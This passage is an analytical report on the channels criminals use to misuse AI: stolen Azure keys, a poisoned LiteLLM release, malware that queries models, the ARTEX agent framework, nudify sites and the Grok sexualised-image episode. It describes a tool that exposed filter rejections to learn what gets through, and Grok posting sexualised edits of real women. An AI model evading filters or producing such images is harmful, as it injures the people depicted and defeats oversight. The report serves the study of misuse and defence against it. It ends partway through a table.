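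In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that people were using customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models, to generate forbidden content. It investigated and found that the keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft says in its complaint that a group used the keys to make thousands of harmful images, among them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

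The content exposed the thieves, and nothing in the complaint suggests that Microsoft first noticed an unusual location or a high bill. If the content was the first sign, someone who uses a stolen key for what looks like ordinary programming has a much better chance of keeping access.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the group as a business with a division of labour. Some members wrote the software, others adapted it and sold access, often at several price levels, and customers used it to make images. The software had a simple interface for using the stolen keys, so customers needed no technical skill. It also showed when Microsoft's filter had rejected a request, which helped the group learn what would get through.

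In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unknown people in a Virginia court, which let it seize a website that the group depended on. Members then began to blame one another, some apparently in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said that it had identified two more people in the United States and was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors there and abroad. The court issued its orders early in the case to stop the activity, and no trial had tested the accusations in the filing.

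Microsoft could not ban the accounts as it usually would, because they belonged to the victims. This may be why it went to court, which takes months and a large company's legal budget.

The evidence is weaker on the scale of the theft and the origin of the keys. Microsoft's public statement says the group collected keys that customers had exposed in public, but the complaint says it is unknown how the group got all of them. The complaint values the stolen service at over $5,000, but that is also the minimum loss that the American computer crime law requires, so the real sum could be anything above it. One of the emails to Microsoft's lawyers mentions more than 3,500 users and possibly millions of dollars, but its sender seems to have wanted somebody else to take the blame.

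The complaint also describes seven of the network's users. Four made abusive images, and the other three got in with stolen keys but don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Seven people are far too few to estimate what share of users made abusive images, and Microsoft had little reason to look for harmless users. But some people apparently used a service built to produce forbidden images just to get free access to a model.

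Microsoft could see only part of the defendants' business. At least three of the four named defendants ran versions of the software that also worked with other companies' AI services, one of them with what appear to be stolen Google keys. Victims of that part of the business would not appear in Microsoft's case.

### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026 thieves got a chance to collect AI keys on a much larger scale through LiteLLM. This free software package lets a program use many companies' models with one connection, so it is very often installed on machines that hold several AI keys. Programmers download it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public library of Python code.

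On 24 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM. The group appears to have got in by compromising a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. The poisoned versions searched each machine for passwords, cloud logins and any keys stored in its settings, and sent what they found to the attackers.

Sources disagree on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes between upload and removal, and counts more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions. PyPI's figure is more believable, because at the normal rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute, all versions together would have been downloaded only about 68,000 times in 40 minutes. LiteLLM also warns anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 that day, more than five hours after the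 first upload.

There were fewer victims than downloads, since automated systems often install the same package repeatedly for one company. One victim said it was among "thousands of companies" affected (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

That victim, Mercor, recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent in June, the malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March, and the intruder downloaded personal data. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with the company and that a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people.

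Nobody in these reports says that the thieves used a stolen AI key to run a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group, whose colleagues worked on many of the break-ins, says that TeamPCP made its money by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. Google says only that the incident "could" expose many AI keys. The gangs seem to have wanted customer records and cloud logins, which they already knew how to sell.

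The thieves may have ignored the AI keys, or the owners may have replaced them in time, since LiteLLM told users to replace every credential on an affected machine. Alternatively, the keys may have gone to brokers and then to resellers, where a few extra requests on a company's account would be hard to notice. The growing share of stolen access in resellers' supply fits the second explanation, but no published evidence connects the keys from this theft to any reseller. Companies usually don't have to tell anyone about a stolen AI key that they replace a week later, although they eventually have to notify the people affected when they lose a database.

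### Misuse by an organisation's own staff

An employee can misuse the company's own account without stealing a key, for example to look up a former partner, prepare a fraud or gather customer records before leaving for a competitor. The 2026 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI contain few cases like these.

In some of the reported cases, the organisation itself was the misuser. LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind one of Anthropic's influence cases, ran about 70 fake news websites and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, changing its politics to suit whoever seems to have been paying. Most of the articles drew little response from real readers. A company like this is not going to report its staff for misuse, and it would pass a check that it exists.

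Rogue employees may rarely appear in the reports because there are few of them. An employer can monitor its own account, so anyone planning a crime would be better off using a free personal account at home. But people don't always plan. One scam worker gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT about taxes.

The way companies buy AI would also hide such cases. Microsoft's standard agreement makes the customer responsible for what its users do. According to the Microsoft complaint, when the monitoring system confirms repeated abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, which usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before it loses access. The employer therefore hears first, and may discipline the employee without anyone outside the company learning about it.

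Customers can apply to switch this monitoring off if they handle confidential or legally regulated data and Microsoft judges their risk of misuse to be low. These are presumably the organisations whose files a dishonest employee would most like to copy. Microsoft's judgement of the risk may be correct, but Microsoft can't check it once monitoring is off.

Counting misuse by customer account can hide misuse by employees. Suppose a company has 20,000 employees and one in 1,000 does something harmful with its AI account in a year. All 20 cases would appear in the provider's records under one otherwise legitimate customer. Misuse by employees can also be mislabeled as theft. If an employee copies the company's key and uses it at home, the activity looks the same to the provider as use of a stolen key, and the employer may report the key as stolen in good faith.

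The rarity of reported insider misuse is probably mostly real for planned crimes such as scams and malware, because a personal account is much safer for the criminal. For snooping on customers or colleagues, or taking data before leaving a job, the rarity more likely reflects who can see the misuse. The job itself creates the temptation in these cases, and the employer's own tools are the ones connected to the data. Microsoft must know how many abuse warnings it sends to business customers each year, and how often the customer replies that an employee was responsible. Publishing those two numbers would give a better picture of insider misuse than any case report so far.

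## Evidence from malware, attackers' servers and criminal markets

Most of the evidence so far, including Microsoft's abuse warnings, depends on a provider seeing the traffic. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a rented server, no model provider sees the traffic, but security researchers may still find traces in malware, on attackers' servers, or in the markets where criminals advertise AI tools.

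These traces suggest that hackers used open-weight models more in the second half of 2026 than before. The traces rarely show whether the hackers ran the models themselves or paid a hosting company, which could have kept records and closed their accounts.

### Malware that contacts a model

Most malware that AI helped to write never contacts a model once it is finished, though the code may show signs of the model's work. Google Threat Intelligence Group found two programs, used against Ukrainian organisations, that a model had padded with harmless code to disguise their purpose. One checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Such padding suggests a model wrote the code, but does not reveal which model or how the attacker reached it.

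A phishing kit that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange loaded its images from Lovable, a service that builds websites from plain-language descriptions, so Google Threat Intelligence Group could identify the product the criminals had used. The criminals could have removed this clue by copying the images elsewhere.

A few malicious programs query an AI model while they run, so researchers can often find the model's name in the program's file. Google's reports from November 2025 to May 2026 describe six such programs.

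| Sample | What the model does | Model | Access channel | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware so that antivirus software won't recognise it | Google's Gemini | Gemini API, with the key stored in the malware | In development |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code that fetches and starts more malware | Gemini | Gemini API | Proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Reads an Android phone's screen and decides where to tap | Gemini | Gemini API, with a key the operators can replace remotely | Not stated |
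| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG | Writes commands that collect documents and system details | Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder | A hosting company's API, probably with stolen keys | Used against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's computer for passwords and keys | Whichever one the victim's tools use | AI tools the victim has already installed | Used in real attacks |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that find, copy and encrypt files | OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b | Self-hosted | Proof of concept |

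Three of the six call Gemini. Google can probably trace calls to its own model more easily than calls to other models, so Gemini's true share may well be smaller. But the security company ESET, not Google, was the first to identify one of the three, PROMPTSPY.

A key stored in malware can be traced directly to an account. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX, whose author had not yet switched on its code-rewriting feature. PROMPTSPY's developers seem to have expected such a ban. They can send a new Gemini key to phones they have already infected, so losing one account would do them little harm.

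HONESTCUE is harder for a provider to catch. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the malware prompts a model for a short program that downloads and runs a file, a request that doesn't look malicious unless you know where the answer goes. A classifier reading the request would probably let it through, but researchers who have the malware can see what the request is for.

Two of the six are known to use open-weight models. ESET reported in August 2025 that PROMPTLOCK, which is only a proof of concept, uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through software for running models on one's own machines. The other is LAMEHUG, which APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, used in June 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this was the first time it had seen malware query a model in a live operation. LAMEHUG is disguised as an image generator. While the victim answers its questions,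 it gets commands from Qwen and runs them. APT28 could have downloaded Qwen, but it sent the requests through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and could have revoked the API keys LAMEHUG used. This makes the access channel closer to stolen API keys than to a self-hosted model.

The model's size gives attackers a reason not to put it inside the malware. This version of Qwen has 32 billion parameters, which take up about 64 gigabytes at the usual precision and about 16 when heavily compressed. Few victims' computers could run it, and a download of that size would be conspicuous. An attacker could instead keep the model on a private server, and the malware's requests to it would look like ordinary contact with the malware's operators. Samples identified as contacting a model therefore over-represent commercial and hosted APIs.

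### An attacker's server left open

Early in 2026, Amazon's threat researchers found a server where an attacker had left working files open to anyone. The files included AI-written attack plans, victims' network settings and the source code of the attacker's tools. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the attacker was probably one Russian speaker or a small group, and was after money.

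Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker got into more than 600 Fortinet FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. They looked for control pages open to the internet and tried common passwords, without using any flaw in the devices. From there they entered several organisations' internal networks, copied complete sets of logins and targeted the backup servers, which ransomware gangs often attack first.

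The attacker used at least two commercial AI providers. One model wrote most of the tools and plans, and the attacker turned to the other when stuck inside a network. The attacker once gave this second model a victim's complete network layout, including working logins, and asked how to get further. Each provider had records of at most its own part of this activity. AWS doesn't name the two companies or explain how the attacker got the accounts.

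The files also recorded failures, which a provider would seldom see. The attacker could follow a plan but struggled when the network didn't match it, and couldn't repair attack code that failed. When a victim had updated its software and closed unused connections, the attacker usually moved on. AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. A provider would have seen many detailed requests about breaking into networks and might have rated the attacker as much more capable.

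AWS could read all this because the attacker was careless, so recovered servers probably over-represent unskilled attackers. Well-run espionage groups are less likely to leave their plans on an open server, though the next case shows that some do.

### Attacks that used DeepSeek

Commercial AI continued to appear in investigations. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes an unknown actor, found in June 2026, who was almost certainly using commercial AI to test ways of getting past security software. By the summer, though, several of the best-known cases involved DeepSeek, which publishes its models for download and also sells access to them.

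In July, a Chinese-speaking attacker was using DeepSeek's models to direct attacks on Asian organisations, according to Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026). A month later, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since a group expanding for other reasons may also adopt new tools.

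The largest cases involve ARTEX, a free framework that its developer published in the summer of 2026 for security testing. Its AI agents divide up the steps of a break-in, from searching for weaknesses to stealing data. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with whichever one the user connects, so an ARTEX attack can go through any access channel.

Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX settings and session histories from the attackers' servers (Vehent, *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, 2026). The attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people, according to an FBI alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The alert also describes an attack through the software supplier ConnectWise, in which the attackers tried to sign in to more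 than 2,250 customers' systems.

CrowdStrike obtained transcripts of work done by the ARTEX AI agents of Vapor Panda, its name for a hacking group linked to China. A server that controlled the agents sometimes exposed its files. In 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and broke into an interior ministry in the Middle East. CrowdStrike's report cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

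*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) notes that Vapor Panda mainly used DeepSeek, along with a second, unidentified commercial model. Vehent, a security engineer, writes that the ARTEX campaigns relied on mid-tier open-weight models, and that banning accounts stops working once attackers run such models on their own machines. Vehent is plainly right about bans, but Vapor Panda's use of DeepSeek doesn't show that it ran the model itself. The group could have downloaded the model, rented it from a hosting company or bought access from DeepSeek. Since it also used a commercial model, it was evidently willing to send at least some requests to a company that might keep them.

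Attackers have little financial reason to buy or rent the expensive chips needed to run a large model themselves, though they may want to if they worry about who can read their requests. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models process) for planning alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at each developer's advertised prices. At those rates, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek and about $1,200 with Opus.

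Even attackers' own logs may list the wrong model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was secretly passing some coding-agent users' requests to Claude in July. A log of those requests would still have listed DeepSeek as the model. Logs may also be wrong when an attacker buys access from a dishonest reseller.

Researchers have also counted ARTEX control pages that are visible from the internet, and the totals differ widely:

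- Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, found 1,465 servers in early November, using data from the internet-scanning company Censys.
- The FBI alert gives more than 1,600 for the same period.
- ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 between 1 June and 24 November.

The third count is probably so much larger because it includes every page that appeared over almost six months. About 90% of those pages first appeared after the developer removed the original code on 8 October, so the removal didn't stop the spread. Some of the pages belong to researchers and companies testing their own defences, and news coverage of the attacks presumably led to more such pages. None of the counts shows which models the servers use.

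### AI tools sold to criminals

Criminals who don't want to set up a framework can buy a finished tool. On the English- and Russian-language criminal forums that Google Threat Intelligence Group monitors, sellers price their tools like ordinary software, with free versions that carry advertisements and subscriptions for extra features. In 2025, sellers advertised almost every notable AI tool as helping with phishing. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), underground markets now also sell custom models, models without their usual restrictions, and hacking services that use AI.

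Sellers' descriptions of criminal AI tools are poor evidence of the access channel those tools use. The sellers of Xanthorox, a toolkit for writing malware and phishing messages, advertised it as a custom AI that ran on its own servers and protected its users' privacy. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an academic paper on regulating open-weight models, repeated the claim and cited Xanthorox as an example of a model built for attacks and run on private infrastructure.

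In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox ran on several other companies' AI products, including Gemini, rather than on a custom model. Its makers had connected these products with free software. Buyers who had paid for privacy had therefore been sending at least some of their requests to Google, which shut down the accounts it found. Xanthorox's advertisement would place it among self-hosted models, but in practice it was closer to an unauthorised reseller.

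Google adds that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones such as Gemini, which also creates a market for stolen API keys. This conclusion may be too broad, because Google was much better placed to discover tools that used Gemini than tools that used only downloaded models. It also predates the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

Trellix, a security company, describes a newer tool that the buyer installs and runs. Its advertisement shows it taking a single web address and finding exposed cloud logins, a known software flaw and a recently appointed security chief to target with a fake message. Trellix couldn't verify that the tool works this well. Trellix argues that self-hosting is its most important feature, because no provider has records of its use or an account to ban.

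That is true only if the model runs on the buyer's machine too. A buyer can host the tool while its requests go to a commercial API. The Xanthorox case is a reason not to rely on a seller's word alone, but researchers who buy such a tool can watch where it sends requests.

Forum discussions have similar problems as evidence. They show what criminals are interested in and complain about, but some posters are selling something or boasting, and people with a working method have good reason to keep quiet about it.

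### What British and American officials reported

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations on security and helps them respond to attacks. In its 2026 annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) said AI was "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of 22 September, there was still no rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes software makers had been issuing.

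Two months later, the NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of attack frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Few official statements have been as direct about access channels, but Martin's account of this one includes no figures and no breakdown between the two. The term "open models" could mean models that attackers run themselves, rent from a hosting company or reach through the developer's API. The NCSC works mainly with victims, so its information about models probably comes from recovered servers and other investigators.

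FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December that uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, says that attackers have run such campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. It is less useful for identifying access channels because its description of the attacks doesn't name a channel or a model. It tells organisations to look for very fast decisions, quick changes after a failed request and immediate use of newly found logins. These signs look the same to a defender on the victim's side whether the attacker uses Claude, a stolen Gemini key or a downloaded copy of Qwen. ThreatRoundup adds that the FBI gives no count of incidents.

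The evidence that open-weight use has risen is fairly strong, even without figures. Of the six malware samples in Google's reports, only one is known to have used an open-weight model in a real attack. The attacker Amazon reported on used commercial services in early 2026. DeepSeek then appeared in investigations in July, August and October, and by November the NCSC was naming open models as one of two common sources.

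The size of the rise is much less certain. Most of the DeepSeek cases involve attackers who speak Chinese or have links to China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell their models, so the cases may partly reflect which models are easiest to buy there. Investigators have also been looking closely at ARTEX, whose users often left their servers exposed, while a hacker who uses Claude Code through a reseller leaves no such server to find.

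In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe gives another reason to expect a rise. Providers of commercial models keep logs that could later expose an attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk held attackers back until the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which he considers the first widely accepted open-weight model that can carry out long tasks without help.

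Careful attackers may plausibly avoid AI services that log their use, but many attackers have used them anyway, including the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations in 2025. Providers' records can't show how many others stayed away, because they cover only people who used the services.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months for hacking skills. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI measured it by finding the closed model that performed about as well as each new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases.

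The first of AISI's two kinds of test consisted of 70 short tasks, from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

The second was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Claude model. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also had no defenders or security software.

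The open-weight models' own safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of the short tasks, but only occasionally. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated what these models can do, because its team didn't try to maximize their performance.

The lag varies with the task. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that compared Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, released in late January 2026, with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out at most about two months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new flaws.

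A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability when the best models improve suddenly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. If the lag had stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would have caught up with them between August and November, though AISI warns that its results don't predict this. Meanwhile, the best closed models have improved further. On 1 December, after two models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

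Attackers don't need the best model for easy targets, however. The NCSC says the attacks it has seen exploited no new weaknesses, and that basic security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacker Amazon reported on broke into 600 firewalls using weak passwords and the commercial models available in January and February. By AISI's measure, an open-weight model released in June was about as good at hacking as the best commercial models from those months. So someone with similar skills could probably run the same campaign today without any provider seeing a request.

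## Sexual images from downloaded models, websites and mainstream chatbots

Open-weight models became a common channel for hacking only in 2026, but they have been an important channel for making sexual images for several years. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) traces their use for this purpose to open-source image generators released in 2021 and 2022, which people could misuse without technical expertise.

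Providers' case reports contain little about AI-generated sexual images, apart from cases such as Storm-2139, whose customers made them with stolen Azure keys. Most of the evidence comes from a hotline, academics, journalists and campaigners, who count images and websites instead of accounts. It suggests that offenders who trade images of child abuse on forums mostly run models on their own machines, while many more people use websites that generate sexual images for them. For about two weeks around the start of 2026, users of X could also get sexual images by asking Grok.

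### What a hotline found

The main hotline evidence comes from *Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The IWF is a British charity that gets images of child sexual abuse removed from the internet, and one of the few hotlines allowed to search for them as well as respond to reports. In 2025 its analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse.

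AI-generated images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded that year, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. But in the first half of 2026 the IWF found 6,310 AI images, about 40% more than in all of 2025, as Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

AI videos rose even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) put 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw. The rise is hard to interpret because the 8,029 images and videos came from only 491 reports, or about 16 each, so a few large collections can change the total a lot. The IWF also warns in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that the total depends on where analysts happen to look.

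The IWF calls open-source models "the tool of choice" for offenders, but it doesn't base this on a count of images. Its analysts record an item as AI-generated only when the file's metadata or the place they found it indicates that AI made it. Metadata sometimes includes the model's name, but the creator can remove it, and the IWF gives no breakdown by model.

The judgement relies on what analysts read in offenders' forums on the dark web. Members warn one another against cloud services, including Grok, because a company could keep their requests and identify who made them. Some forums ban people for trying to use these services. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one forum, some of them trained on images of known victims. The IWF also suspects that the release of open-source video models in 2025 helped cause the jump in videos, but says this is its analysts' impression,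 not something they record.

This is good evidence about forum members. Their motive makes sense, and Saxe gives the same one for hackers who avoid services that keep logs. It is weaker evidence about offenders in general, because few people on a forum that bans users of cloud tools will admit to using them.

The IWF has also found subscription platforms where customers choose from models of children to generate images. Members of the public reached other sites, which combine sexual chat with abuse images, through advertisements on mainstream social media. In these cases someone else runs the model, so the customer doesn't need a forum or a powerful computer. Police cases don't always involve open-source models either. A British man convicted in 2024 had used a commercial 3D-modelling program with an AI function.

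### Downloadable models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute studied the supply of models made to depict real people. Anyone can adjust an open-weight image generator to reproduce one person's face or body, then publish the adjusted version, called a variant, for others to download. The team examined the descriptions and download records of variants on two popular sites, Hugging Face and Civitai.

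Russell and Mittelstadt's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) reports nearly 35,000 model variants built to depict identifiable people, mostly women, with almost 15 million downloads since late 2022.

The average variant had been downloaded about 430 times, which suggests that many were used by more than one person. But downloads are a poor measure of misuse, because one person may download dozens of variants and some people use them for satire or fan art. The study relied on metadata, so it shows what people published and how often others downloaded it, but not what anyone made with it.

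The two sites can see who uploads a variant and can remove it, but they can't see what happens after a download. Civitai has since updated its policy, but this doesn't affect copies that people already have. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* links to the policy change.

Download counts also exclude people who get someone else to make the image and may never have used a model themselves. On the message board 4chan, users post photographs of women they know and ask strangers to alter them. Those who do gain status on the board, and some sell their services.

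### Nudify services

Most people who want such an image probably don't install anything. A nudify service is a website, app or chat bot that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a sexual image of them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (2026), which studies online harm, found 181 such websites in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* and says these tools typically run on open-weight image generators.

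The forum images and the nudify images therefore both come from open-weight models, but the access channels differ. A nudify customer sends a photograph to a company that runs the model, much as a ChatGPT user sends a question to OpenAI. The company has the photograph and usually a payment, so it could identify at least some of its customers, but it has no reason to stop them because the misuse is its business.

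ISD estimates that the 181 sites had 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Someone who visited three sites presumably counts three times. ISD included face-swapping tools, clothes-changing tools like those fashion companies use, and general image editors without safeguards. Many of their visitors may have wanted something harmless.

In *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted just over 10 million visits in October 2025 to ten of the top nudify sites it tracks. The ten largest sites on ISD's list had 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. The two teams may have estimated traffic differently, but much of the fivefold gap probably comes from ISD's broader list.

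The market's growth is also uncertain. In 2023 the research company Graphika found 34 providers with 24 million visitors in one month. ISD found more than five times as many sites but only about 1.7 times as many visitors, and some of the extra visitors must come from its longer list. Visits to Indicator's ten sites rose by 4% in six months. Demand therefore looks large and fairly steady. ISD examined 28 sites closely and found at least 12 groups of sites that seemed to share an operator, so there are fewer businesses than websites.

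Children can use most of these services. Of the 163 sites that ISD could reach from Britain, two checked visitors' ages, 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were adults, and the other 100 did neither. When thousands of sexual deepfakes spread through South Korean schools and universities in 2024, more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers, according to the IWF.

British figures are consistent with this. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), in the first half of 2026 under-18s made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. These reports include images edited without AI, and they don't identify the tool used. A classmate who makes such an image is far more likely to have used a website than to have trained a model, but there seems to be no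 survey data on this.

### Companies that serve the nudify sites

Nudify sites depend on ordinary internet companies. ISD checked which of these companies each of the 181 sites used. The first four companies in the table provide infrastructure, and the last five are payment brands.

| Company | What it provides | Sites out of 181 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Delivery of web pages and protection against attacks | 104 |
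| Google | Software for managing tracking code | 93 |
| Namecheap | Registration of web addresses | 65 |
| Vercel | Hosting of web pages | 28 |
| Square | Payments | 39 |
| Stripe | Payments | 27 |
| PayPal | Payments | 20 |
| Visa | Card payments | 19 |
| Mastercard | Card payments | 14 |

The payment numbers are much less reliable than the others. ISD counted a payment company if its name, logo or code appeared on the site, and didn't check whether the site could take payments through it. A Visa logo may be there only to reassure customers. On the sites it examined closely, ISD found that card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. It found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies or the infrastructure companies knew what they were being used for.

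Some sites also accept the currency of the messaging app Telegram, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Both companies ban nudify apps, but these purchases mean they indirectly help people pay for the same service.

Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports a similar pattern in an earlier sample of 85 sites. Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Some sites used Coinbase, PayPal, Telegram or the payment company Mercuryo, either directly or through an intermediary. None of these companies appears to run the models, and a company can host a web page without seeing the images that customers make. It isn't publicly known whose computers run most of the models.

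Few visits to the largest nudify sites come from advertising, although it has attracted the most criticism. Display advertising accounted for only 2.7% of visits to the ten largest sites ISD studied, and social media for 3.6%. More than half of visits came directly, and a quarter came from search engines. The most popular services often rely on referrals from adult websites and seem to have many repeat customers, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. Advertisements may matter more to new, little-known services. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, although Meta had promised to act against them.

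App stores acted against nudify apps, at least for a while. ISD easily found the apps in both Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer returned them in June.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the end of December 2025, it gained a feature that let users edit photographs of real people with a short request. Users replied to photographs that women had posted and asked Grok to undress the women or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results in the same thread, where the women and everyone else could see them.

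The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days, and estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women (*Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, 2026). Its reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand.

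The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. It applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images and got about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days, which explains at least part of the difference between the two estimates.

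CCDH's best-known figure, that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of children, is extrapolated from 101 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages would widen it.

Neither estimate measures how many images were non-consensual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine consent. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves or of invented people. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in an incident database, nevertheless calls all 3 million non-consensual. Both counts also leave out any images that people made privately with Grok, because they cover only images on X.

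xAI restricted the image feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January and blocked "undressing" edits on 14 January. By then, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States were among the governments that had started to investigate. The European Union opened its own investigation later that month. Several countries banned Grok, according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily, and the British government pressed X to comply with the law.

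The counting stopped just as the first restriction began, so nobody has measured how well requiring a paid subscription worked as a barrier. ISD tracked requests instead, and found about 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most dated from the end of December to 11 January. Users still posted more than 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok seems to have stopped complying. ISD's search evidently missed many requests, since its total is about a seventh of the number of images that CCDH estimated for 11 days.

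### Did Grok produce more images than the other tools?

CCDH's estimate amounts to about 270,000 sexualised images a day. There is no comparable figure for nudify sites or downloaded models, but it's possible to calculate how many images they would need to produce to match that rate.

| Source of images | Usage | Output needed to match Grok's daily rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 181 nudify sites (ISD) | 40.1 million visitors a month | One image for every five visitors |
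| Ten top nudify sites (Indicator) | 10 million visits a month | Four images for every five visits |
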